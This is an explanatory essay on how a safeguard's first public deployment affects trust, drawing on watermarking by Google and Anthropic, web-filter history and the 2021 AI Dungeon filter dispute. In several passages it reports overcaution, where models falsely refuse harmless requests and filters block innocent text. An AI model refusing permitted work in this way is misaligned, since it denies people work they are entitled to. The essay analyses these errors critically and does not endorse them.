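# How a safety technique's first public use shapes whether it is later trusted

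## What is meant by a technique's first public use, and by trust in it?

A safeguard is a technique or rule meant to prevent harm from an AI system, and most people learn of one when a company turns it on in a product they already use. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024, and the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), drew little protest. When Anthropic described a version of the same method for its chatbot Claude in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), dozens of users posted that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). The two methods are closely related, so part of the difference in reaction probably comes from the circumstances, including how people first heard of the technique.

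### The techniques

A language model is the program behind a chatbot. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good and bad answers.

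A content filter is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as forbidden. *AEGIS* (2024), a technical paper on building such filters, describes one that has to sort both prompts and answers in real time into risk categories, including self-harm and controlled substances. Filters let some harmful text through and flag some harmless text (a false positive).

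A refusal comes from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline certain requests. A false refusal occurs when the model declines a harmless request. Users often cannot tell whether a filter or the model stopped their request, so they can easily blame the wrong one.

Watermarking changes the random choice among tokens and leaves the request unchanged. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and ordinarily a random number decides which. A watermarking system derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The reader sees ordinary text, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage matches the choices the key would have produced, and estimate how likely the model is to have helped write it. Short passages, and passages with only one right answer, give the detector little evidence.

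### Public use and noticed use

A technique is a method that many companies can apply, and a deployment is one company's use of it in one product. Deployments of the same technique can differ in who runs it, whom it affects, whether users can switch it off, and what reason the company gives. Google and Anthropic, for example, used nearly the same technique to watermark text but gave different reasons. Google presented its watermark as a way to identify AI-generated content and so limit misinformation and phishing. Anthropic said it added its watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to confine the watermark to one region.

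The first public use of a technique is the first deployment that ordinary users could meet. The first noticed use is the first that many people knew about and argued over, and it may come years afterwards. For text watermarking the gap was more than two years. News coverage at the start was neutral: Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) described a way to identify AI text without altering its quality or meaning. There was some criticism. Thompson (2024), in *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*, objected that Gemini embedded a "secret and invisible" mark in its answers. But awareness stayed low enough that, on Google's own developer forum, a person answering the question *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* got it wrong, and had to post a correction after checking with the team. (It does.)

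If first impressions matter, they presumably come from the first use people notice. This complicates any study of the subject, because people argue over deployments they resent. A list of first noticed uses will therefore contain more bad ones than a list of first public uses would, and it will omit safeguards that never attracted attention.

### What counts as trust

Nobody can observe trust in a technique directly, and the most obvious evidence of it is what people say about the technique. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, started from the expectation that people would favour systems that moderate their output to prevent harm, because earlier research had found general support for moderating harmful content on online platforms. The study also cautioned that people might judge the moderation of machine-made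 text differently. Surveys have a further limit, because a respondent can approve of harm prevention in general and still resent a filter that blocked one of their own requests.

Continued use is a stricter test of trust than complaints, and the two can give different results. Subscription Insider noted that Anthropic told reporters it had seen no overall rise in cancellations, though this was the company's own account and came within days of the news. Adoption by other companies takes longer to show. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only Google as having a text watermark in use. OpenAI had built one for research but not shipped it, and the institute found none at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu. A year later, by Anthropic's count, around 190 signatories had joined the EU code of practice on marking AI-generated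 content. That is a large change in adoption, but the companies faced a legal deadline, so it is poor evidence that their opinion of the technique had improved.

The last measure is whether legislators require a technique, restrict it or leave it alone. This measure, too, can give a different result from the others, because a law may require a technique that users dislike. In August 2026, customers were angry about text watermarking, but subscriptions appeared stable, adoption was growing and the law required it. Calling a technique "distrusted" therefore means little without saying who distrusts it and by which measure.

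### The thesis and its rivals

The idea to be tested is a causal chain. A company deploys a safeguard, and people come to understand it under some description, such as "censorship" or "child protection". This description, or framing, then affects what researchers work on, what other companies adopt and what lawmakers write. Any link can fail. For example, a filter may irritate its users without acquiring a lasting framing, or the framing may last but not change anyone's behaviour.

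At least four other explanations could account for the same distrust. The first is that people may dislike what the technique does. A filter that blocks harmless requests is a nuisance whoever runs it. If this fully explains the distrust, complaints should appear at every deployment with a similar error rate and fade when engineers lower that rate. The watermark contrast counts against this explanation, though not decisively, because some Claude subscribers feared that clients or employers would detect the mark in their work, which is a drawback of the technique itself. Other complaints are harder to attribute to the technique. Goedecke argues in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that watermarking neither worsens the text nor violates users' privacy. If that is right, objections on those two grounds must have come from something other than the technique's effects.

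Trust in a safeguard may instead depend on the operator's reputation. If so, we would expect people who distrust a company to distrust each safeguard it uses, but not the same safeguard when another company uses it.

Political conflict is a third possible explanation for the distrust. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that Elon Musk had led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing guardrails that limit what AI can say, and that his allies saw those guardrails as symptoms of a "woke mind virus". If politics explains the distrust, opinion should divide as it did in earlier disputes about social media, and should differ in countries where those disputes divided people differently.

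The censorship framing may also be older than the deployment. *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, an essay about social media, defines moderation as a business giving its customers the experience they want, and censorship as a third party blocking an exchange that both sides want. By that test, a single AI filter can be moderation for a user who would rather not see violent images and censorship for a novelist who asked for a battle scene. Dates help here because, if people were already calling such filtering censorship before any AI company did it, the first deployment prompted the complaint but was not the source of the idea.

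These explanations can all be partly true of the same case. The best evidence for the thesis would come from two deployments of the same technique, by companies of similar standing and in a similar political climate. The deployments would differ in how the public first encountered them, and a lasting difference in trust would follow. Without such a pair, we can look at the order of events. If the thesis is right, the framing should appear after the deployment, be applied to companies that had no part in it, and persist after the fault that provoked it is gone. Experiments on first impressions can show that such an effect is possible, but not that it decided any particular case.

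### An early warning from within the field

A similar thesis was circulating before ChatGPT existed. On 23 September 2022, a writer using the name Yitz posted "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage" to LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The forum's *Censorship* index page lists the post with 149 points and 42 comments, and a second discussion took place on the Effective Altruism Forum.

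Yitz had image generators mainly in mind. The post opens with a scenario in which a user types something innocuous and gets a notice that the system has withheld the results and may suspend the account. The next prompt produces something gory or bigoted that the filter missed. The company describes all this as safety in its press release, but Yitz suspected that the real motive was liability. Yitz also argued that a filter hides what a model can still produce, which makes the model look safer than it is. Finally, Yitz predicted spillover, in which a judgement about one thing carries over to others of its kind. People who meet these blocks under the name "AI safety" would, in Yitz's view, dismiss the whole field, including researchers concerned with human extinction.

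Yitz offered as evidence a handful of tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Commenters quickly criticized this evidence. One pointed out that none of the tweets had reached 1,000 likes, and claimed they could find two opposing tweets for each one in the post. Others replied that even a poor sample carries some information, and that hostile remarks may predict how people will vote whether or not they have merit.

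Several commenters offered other explanations. One held that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics predated filters and was about much more than them, so filters had contributed little. Another thought companies were responding sensibly to earlier embarrassments such as Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls had manipulated into posting racist tweets. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant attributed the hostility to centrist, conservative and libertarian distrust of large technology companies, and another answered that people on the left were just as frustrated when filters blocked sex education or queer topics. Perhaps the most useful reply was a question: who understands both kinds of safety work, dislikes the filtering, sympathises with the effort to prevent catastrophe, and still confuses the two? Nobody in the thread gave an example. The discussion is good evidence that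 the worry existed in 2022 and that some strangers were scornful, but weak evidence that filters had reduced support for the field.

Yitz's remedies also met resistance. The post recommended keeping unwanted material out of the training data rather than blocking users' requests, admitting when liability was the reason for a restriction, and using separate names for separate kinds of safety work. Yitz conceded that some of this rested on intuition. One critic read the first suggestion as advice on hiding censorship, and preferred obvious blocks so that users would know that nothing was being concealed from them.

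### Two meanings of "safety"

The call for separate names arose because "safety" was being used in two senses. Another LessWrong commenter observed that platforms such as YouTube already used "trust and safety" for work on problems like pornography and racism. Much technical writing on language models follows that usage, and *AEGIS* states that by "safety" it means content safety. The other sense is the prevention of catastrophe, above all the loss of human control over very capable systems. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this sense to the early days of cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines could come to dominate people. The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a researcher in the field, describes how the two senses cause confusion about safety researchers. People who want AI to advance faster mistake them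 for ethicists, and ethicists mistake them for people who want AI to advance faster.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad meaning. They define a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes content filters and watermarks, as well as work on bias, privacy and bioterrorism. Many researchers use a narrower definition that restricts the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition matters because it affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear. They want closer integration, whereas Yitz wanted distinct labels. The disagreement is partly about audience, since Yitz was thinking of strangers who see the word "safety" in an error message.

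New labels might not have helped much. A later contributor to LessWrong argued that the confusion has a basis in fact, because a chatbot will refuse both to write an erotic story and to explain how to make a plague, and will give the same justification each time. The contributor thought both refusals probably came from similar techniques and similar teams. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, however, the investor Mike Solana called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put existential risk under the same heading as decisions such as which ethnicities an image generator should depict.

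Governments have since acted on the distinction. The UK's AI Safety Institute focused partly on misinformation and bias when it was founded, Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the new name better describes priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and adds that their work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was among those who objected, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Four months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the American institute's name too. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained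 of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Both statements address arguments about speech, but neither mentions a particular filter, refusal or chatbot, so the political explanation fits the two renamings at least as well as a reaction to any one deployment does.

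## Why might a first encounter count for more than later ones?

A bad start can hurt a safeguard's reputation for years only if later experience fails to outweigh it. People might interpret later results in light of early errors, or they might stop using the system and never see later results. They might also describe the technique to others who never saw the first deployment. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, though mostly with robots, image classifiers and older machines rather than with filters or watermarks.

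### Early errors and late errors

The simplest test is to keep the errors the same and change their order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, while others started with all the wrong ones, and everyone rated their trust on a seven-point scale after every five pictures. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university coursework in entomology.

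Order made a large difference to the trained participants but no detectable difference to the novices, who missed many of the errors and trusted the system too much either way. Trained participants who saw the errors first started with low trust and mostly stayed there, even as the labels became correct. One wrote that accuracy "got much better towards the end" but that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Five of the 27 people in this group said their trust had fallen, although the system was improving. The interaction between training and order accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in average trust that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared of about 0.20, calculated from the published test statistic).

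That figure probably overstates the power of first impressions. It is based on the average of all eight ratings, and halfway through the task one group had seen 19 right labels out of 20 while the other had seen none. Even a fair judge who saw the right labels first would have given higher ratings for most of the study. Measures from the end of the task avoid this problem. The trained participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on order, but the effect of order on a standard trust questionnaire fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

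*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trust recovers over several days. In three sessions, two days apart, 201 people tried to find suitable housing with optional help from an advice system. The advice in each session was either all correct or all wrong, and eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible sequence. Among people who had only one good session, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a good first session can raise all three trust ratings and a good last session only one. Among people who had two good sessions, order made no significant difference.

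Trust also recovered in this study. People who got wrong advice in the first session and right advice afterwards reported more trust after the second session and still more after the third. Behaviour recovered too. In the group whose first two sessions were both bad, about 70% of those who looked at the system's suggestion in the third session accepted it. It presumably helped that they could check the suggested house against the requirements before submitting it.

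Other experiments have found that late failures do more harm than early ones. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm delivering furniture parts, in three different orders. Trust afterwards averaged 2.59 out of 7 when the failures came last. It averaged 3.68 when they came first, almost exactly the same as when they came in the middle, so early failures did no extra harm.

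The conflict may depend on when researchers ask people about their trust. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that questionnaires at the end of a session do not show the trust people lose when a robot becomes unreliable early on. A review by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a series of such experiments, in which people supervised a robot driving through a course of boxes. In surveys after the run, failures in the middle or at the end did the most damage to trust. When people reported changes in trust continuously, early failures also had an effect. Evidently, the damage from an early failure can largely fade by the end of the session.

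How bad the start is also matters, and people may forgive a weak start but not a nearly useless one. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, people judged which colour was dominant in a display over 300 trials, each with an automated recommendation. Trust grew in a group whose recommendations improved from 70% to 100% correct, but declined in a group whose recommendations improved from 50% to 100%.

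People can forgive even a plain failure if successes follow quickly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people bet real money on whether a robot would put a bottle in the bin. They combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 to 5. Watching the robot fumble the bottle lowered the score by 3.40 on average. After two further videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. People whose first video showed only a failure still scored 0.70 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) lower than everyone else. But everyone else had also seen one more success, so the difference cannot be attributed to order alone.

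There is less evidence on language models. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy. The researchers also found a related error in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. If this holds for safeguards, blocking an obviously innocent request should damage trust especially badly, because anyone could have seen that the request was harmless.

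### From one system to others of its kind

A bad deployment could also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 preregistered studies in which 3,724 people learned about failures in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised more from an algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as an outgroup whose members are much alike, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms. People who see algorithms this way would treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others.

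Moral judgements spread in a similar way. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 people judged an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. When the assistant acted immorally, they thought worse of it and of assistants of its kind in general, whether chatbot or human. Across the paper's two experiments, however, people judged AIs more harshly than humans after one of them misbehaved.

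The effect of a bad first encounter with a safeguard depends largely on how widely people generalise from it. Someone annoyed by a filter might think worse of that company, of all AI filters, of chatbots, or of AI safety research. The experiments in the two papers measured judgements about other systems or assistants of the same kind. They did not test whether people generalise much further, as they would have to for the backlash against AI safety research that Yitz predicted.

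Older work on automation gives some reason to doubt even the smaller jump. Lewis and colleagues describe a finding that a fault in one subsystem made people distrust other functions that subsystem controlled, but not similar subsystems that worked independently. Those people were operating the equipment, though, and could learn which parts failed together, while a newspaper reader has no such way to learn whether two companies' filters share a fault.

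Spillover would spread the harm from a late failure as well as an early one. The first use of a technique counts for more only because people know of few other examples at that point. If they have heard of only one AI filter, they attribute its faults to AI filters in general, whereas they would weigh a tenth filter's failure against nine other examples. This seems plausible, but it is an inference from the outgroup explanation, not an experimental result.

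### Losing trust and gaining it

Many researchers who study risk think trust is much easier to destroy than to create. The standard source is Slovic (1993), *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. Slovic asked people how good and bad events at nuclear plants would affect their trust, and the bad events had a much larger effect. The respondents were college students, as *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) notes. Slovic argued that participatory democracy, together with technological and social change, systematically destroys trust, and did not blame disputes about risk on public ignorance or irrationality.

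The asymmetry may arise partly because bad events are more visible and attract more news coverage. This is especially true of content filters, because users can post screenshots of ridiculous blocks but have no reason to post about correct ones.

Later studies confirmed the asymmetry but found a larger role for what people already believed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events had more impact. They chose a subject that already divided the public, which let them examine the role of existing attitudes. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) covered two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply, in which the effect of news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry.

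These results suggest that a trusted company can survive a bad launch and that a distrusted one gains little from a good launch. This fits the reputation explanation better than the thesis about first use. Summarising decades of research in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, Eiser and White (2005) report that people put more trust in those they see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. People can form all of these judgements before any particular product appears.

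The asymmetry between failures and successes also doesn't, by itself, make early events count for more. Suppose each failure lowers trust by three points and each success raises it by one. Three successes and one failure then leave trust where it started, whatever their order. The robot bets were roughly similar, with a drop of 3.40 points after one fumble and a gain of 1.31 after one clean success, yet confidence recovered after two successes. Order makes a lasting difference only if an early event changes how people interpret later ones or whether they see them.

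### Leaving before the evidence arrives

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this problem. People and organisations often look averse to risk and change, and the paper explored how this could come from the way they learn rather than from temperament or culture, the usual explanations. Denrell later wrote in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad will correct overestimates but not underestimates.

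A small calculation shows how much the first experience can matter. Suppose that 80% of the blocks a user gets from a filter are justified and 20% are not. The user starts undecided, keeps a tally, and leaves as soon as unjustified blocks outnumber justified ones. Let x be the chance that this ever happens. With probability 0.2 the first block is unjustified and the user leaves at once. With probability 0.8 it is justified, which puts the filter one ahead. The tally must then fall by one to become level, which has probability x, and by one more for the user to leave, which again has probability x. Therefore:

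x = 0.2 + 0.8x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.25 (0.2/0.8). The smaller one applies because the tally tends to move in the filter's favour, so a quarter of users eventually leave a filter that is right four times out of five. The first block accounts for 20 of those 25 percentage points, and all later blocks account for the other five.

People who leave have also seen a highly unrepresentative sample of the filter's blocks. For anyone who left after one block, the only block they saw was unjustified. Across everyone who leaves, the average share of unjustified blocks is about 93%, compared with a true rate of 20%. Those who stay will eventually see something close to the true rate. If the company then improves the filter, the people who left will not find out, even though they have the worst opinion of it.

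The result changes completely if users cannot leave, for example because their employer requires the product. Someone whose first block was unjustified would get back to an even tally after fewer than two further blocks, on average, and after a hundred blocks, the first would be a hundredth of the evidence. If users can leave, one who waits until unjustified blocks are two ahead has only a 1 in 16 chance of ever leaving, or about 6%. Halving the error rate to 10% while users stay impatient gives a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11%. In this model, a little initial goodwill therefore keeps more users than halving the error rate does.

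The calculation assumes that the error rate never changes, that each block is independent of the last, that users can tell which blocks were justified, and that they learn only from their own experience. The last two assumptions are doubtful. A person who never makes a harmful request will find every block unjustified, however accurate the filter is across all users, and will object to these errors equally whenever they happen. People also hear about the product from friends and the news, so some will leave before the filter has ever blocked them, and others will come back when they hear that it has improved.

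Few people give up a chatbot altogether because of its filter, and using it less is probably more common. Denrell extended the theory to cases where people merely sample a disappointing option less often, and the bias remains. In a small example from the housing experiment, the share of people who opened the advice system fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last in the group that got wrong advice in every session. Tolmeijer and colleagues also had to exclude 26 participants from the trust analysis because they had never opened the system.

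Avoidance is the best candidate explanation for why a first encounter has a lasting effect, because it doesn't assume that people are irrational or that they give early events extra weight. But it applies only to safeguards that users notice and can avoid. Users don't notice an invisible watermark, for example, so they have no good or bad experiences with it to learn from.

### How a description settles

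So far the argument has been about a person's own first encounter with a technique, which is rarely the technique's first public use. Someone who first opens a chatbot in 2026 encounters the filters in use that year. An earlier deployment can influence that person only through other people's accounts of it.

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a theory of how such descriptions settle. Different groups at first see the same device differently and argue until one interpretation prevails, which Pinch and Bijker called closure. Their main example was the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century, which athletic young men admired for its daring, while many women and older men saw a machine that would throw them over the handlebars. Closure can come through persuasion alone, when a group comes to believe the problem has gone away. It can also come when people find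 that the device solves a different problem.

The air-filled tyre won acceptance by solving a different problem from the one it was made for. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it. Then riders on air tyres began to win races, and people came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. This counts against a simple version of the first-use thesis, because the public's first view of the tyre did not last. The mockery ended when the tyre succeeded at something its critics cared about. A filter or a watermark is less likely to win over critics this way, because its successes are mostly harms that did not happen.

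The political theorist Langdon Winner later objected that this kind of sociology studies the groups that take part in the argument and neglects those with no say in it. The objection matters for AI safeguards because subscribers, journalists and legislators can voice their views, while the people a safeguard protects may not know it exists.

In 1994, Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash gave the name "technological frames" to the assumptions and expectations through which people understand a technology. They studied a consulting firm that had introduced Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages. The firm's technologists expected it to change how consultants worked together, but many of the consultants had little training in it and understood it by analogy with software they already knew, so they used it as a personal tool. Users of a new safeguard may well understand it by analogy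 with something familiar too. The study covered only one firm early in its adoption of one product, so it is better evidence that frames form quickly than that they last.

Economists use the term path dependence for processes in which small early events affect the eventual outcome. A standard model starts with an urn holding two balls, one marked "censorship" and one marked "protection". Each time somebody talks about a safeguard, they draw a ball at random, use that word, and put the ball back with another of the same kind. If the first draw is "censorship", that word's expected long-run share rises from a half to two-thirds, and it has a 75% chance of ending up as the more common description. The first draw has this much influence because the urn held only two balls, not because the speaker had any special authority.

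In this model, a first use should matter less when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with ten of each kind, the same first draw raises the expected share of "censorship" only to 52%. If people were already arguing about whether filtering is censorship years before AI companies arrived, a single deployment could not have changed the balance much. A first use should matter more for a technique that has no established description.

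The best-known historical example of path dependence, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists kept using QWERTY because it came early, even though better layouts existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor. A safeguard's bad reputation may likewise have lasted because it came first or because it was accurate.

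### From the laboratory to a reputation

The order experiments are very short compared with the life of a technique. The insect study took about 20 minutes. The housing study covered about four days, and its participants earned a bonus for coming back. Such payments keep people using a system they might otherwise abandon, so laboratory studies may make trust look easier to recover than it is. They may also exaggerate the effect of first impressions, because participants know only what the researchers show them about the system. A person choosing a chatbot also has rival products, news coverage and political loyalties to go on.

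Most of these experiments are also about competence. A robot that drops a bottle has failed at what everyone wanted it to do, and a few successes are enough to restore trust. Complaints about safeguards often concern motive, such as whom the filter serves or why the company added a watermark. Violette and colleagues came across this distinction by accident. When the robot put a marker pen in a mug instead of putting the bottle in the bin, some participants thought it had disobeyed rather than lacked the skill. Better performance may do little to restore trust in a system whose purpose people object to.

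People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. Lewis and colleagues describe two studies in which a robot guided people during a fire emergency. In a computer simulation, people who had seen the robot perform badly trusted it less and were less likely to follow it. The same researchers then staged an emergency in a real campus building, just after a robot had led participants to a waiting room by a roundabout route. Participants generally followed it anyway, including some who had rated it a poor guide.

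## How did filtering of AI output come to be called censorship?

People had been calling filters censorship for about 25 years before a filter on AI-written text caused a big public dispute in 2021, so the association was already fairly well established. The earlier argument was about web filters, the programs that schools, libraries and parents installed to keep children away from pornography and other material they thought unsuitable.

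### Web filters and "censorware"

Most web filters checked the address of each requested page against a list of forbidden addresses, and some also looked for forbidden words. In *Blacklisting Bytes*, a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Finkelstein and Tien (2001) estimated how long it would take to check the web by hand. A person judging one page a minute could check about 100,000 pages in a working year. The web already had some 800 million pages in 1999, so checking them all would take 8,000 working years.

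Matching words was faster but produced ridiculous errors. The Free Expression Policy Project's *Internet Filters* (2006) mentions sites blocked for containing "Middlesex County" or "magna cum laude". One program blocked a page about the exploration of Mars, presumably because the letters "sex" run across the gap in "Mars Exploration". According to a chapter on web filtering from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, errors like these are why blocking software "got a bad reputation initially". This explanation fits the thesis that a technique's first use shapes later trust, though it concerns an older technology and is a commentator's explanation rather than a measurement.

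Other blocks looked deliberate. Companies kept their lists secret until July 1996, when the journalists Brock Meeks and Declan McCullagh revealed what several contained. According to Finkelstein's *Internet Blocking Programs and Privatized Censorship*, the programs blocked feminist discussions, support groups for gay youth and animal-rights organisations as well as pornography. They also blocked the sites of some early supporters. The writer Jonathan Wallace had recommended blocking software in a 1996 book as a private way to avoid pornography. He writes in The Spectacle's *What Censorware Means to Me* that by the time the book reached the shops, these products had started blocking his website, beginning with the page about the book.

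The word "censorware" was in use by April 1997, when *Censorware battle heats up; CyberSitter blacklist now public* (McCullagh, 1997) applied it to a product called CyberSitter. Finkelstein and Tien later defended the term because they thought "filter" suggested removing impurities, when the real purpose was to let an authority control what other people could read. As evidence, they pointed to a product that blocked translation and privacy services, which published nothing harmful but could help readers get around the block. On this view, a filter that made no mistakes would still be censorware.

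Schools and libraries adopted filters despite the name "censorware". In 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which made filters a condition of certain federal funding for schools and libraries, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. By 2002, 73% of public schools and 43% of libraries used filters, according to InternetNews' *Study*. Newspapers did not necessarily adopt the hostile name. The Independent used "censorware" but attributed it to critics, adding "as opponents call them".

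Many of these institutions also chose settings that blocked more than necessary. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) tested how filters affected searches for health information. The filters blocked 1.4% of health sites at the loosest setting and nearly 25% at the strictest, according to KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*. The stricter settings blocked only slightly more pornography. Yet InternetNews reported that only one of 20 school districts and library systems surveyed used the loosest setting. According to CBLDF, a free-speech group for comics, a 2014 review by the American Library Association found that filters still worked badly. Because both the errors and the complaints about them lasted, the history of web filters doesn't show whether people would have kept using the word "censorware" if the errors had been fixed.

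### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude, a small company in Utah. The player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game came out in December 2019 and had more than a million players within about two months, as Utah Business reported. In July 2020 Latitude moved it to GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI rented to other companies. OpenAI made most of these customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

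The game already had a filter, an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found it improved the erotic writing, because the output used more euphemisms. This was the first public use of filtering in the game, and it caused nothing like the later revolt. In February 2021 Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid unwanted content than clamp down on it.

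Two months later Latitude did clamp down. OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gave a slightly different account in AI Dungeon's 2023 help page *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it had raised the problem with OpenAI. In either case, OpenAI changed its content policy to ban such material, and Latitude agreed with the rule. Latitude then had to write a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. It wrote its own, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

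Latitude turned the filter on without warning on 26 April 2021. Some players began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and were already speculating about censorship when the company explained itself in a blog post the next day. The filter also flagged harmless text, most famously a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and another story in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye. The filter also missed some passages that clearly broke the rule.

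Latitude also said that its staff would review flagged passages, even in private stories, and might read the player's other stories if a flag looked correct. On 28 April a security researcher announced that a flaw, by then fixed, had made every story in the game accessible to outsiders. The researcher had examined 188,000 stories and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them. According to the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), the researcher had reported the same flaw before, and it had come back. Latitude admits in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell players. As a result, players learned in the same week that staff might read their private stories and that a stranger already had access to them.

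A month later, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text for a safeguard, OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI had shared the stories. It again delayed telling players, which it attributes to legal advice and to OpenAI's requirement that all announcements have OpenAI's approval.

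By then OpenAI was requiring the game to use OpenAI's own filter after all. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a gentler arrangement that OpenAI and Latitude agreed on in August 2021. A request that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own, slower models instead of stopping the game. This is an early example of a fallback, in which a different and usually weaker model handles a request that would otherwise be blocked. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month.

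Latitude admitted considerably more in its 2023 help page. It said it had "rushed" the filter and executed it poorly, and that an automatic system had wrongly banned some players. Both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model had contained unsafe material, so the game itself sometimes wrote the forbidden scenes, and in some cases Latitude then banned the player.

### What players objected to

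Players used "censorship" for several complaints that had different remedies. They objected mostly to where the rule would lead, and few defended the material it banned. One user, quoted by Utah Business, said a ban on underage content "might be perfectly acceptable to almost everyone" but expected the company to keep widening it. OpenAI's broader filter gave this fear some basis. Latitude had also sold the game on its freedom, and even the statement announcing the filter included the phrase "promoting freedom of thought and expression" (Screen Rant, 2021).

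The errors were a separate complaint, and even a fairly accurate filter would have produced many of them. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its flags would be right (95 out of 1,094). Catching every violation would hardly change that figure. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrong flags to about 100, and nearly half of all flags would be right.

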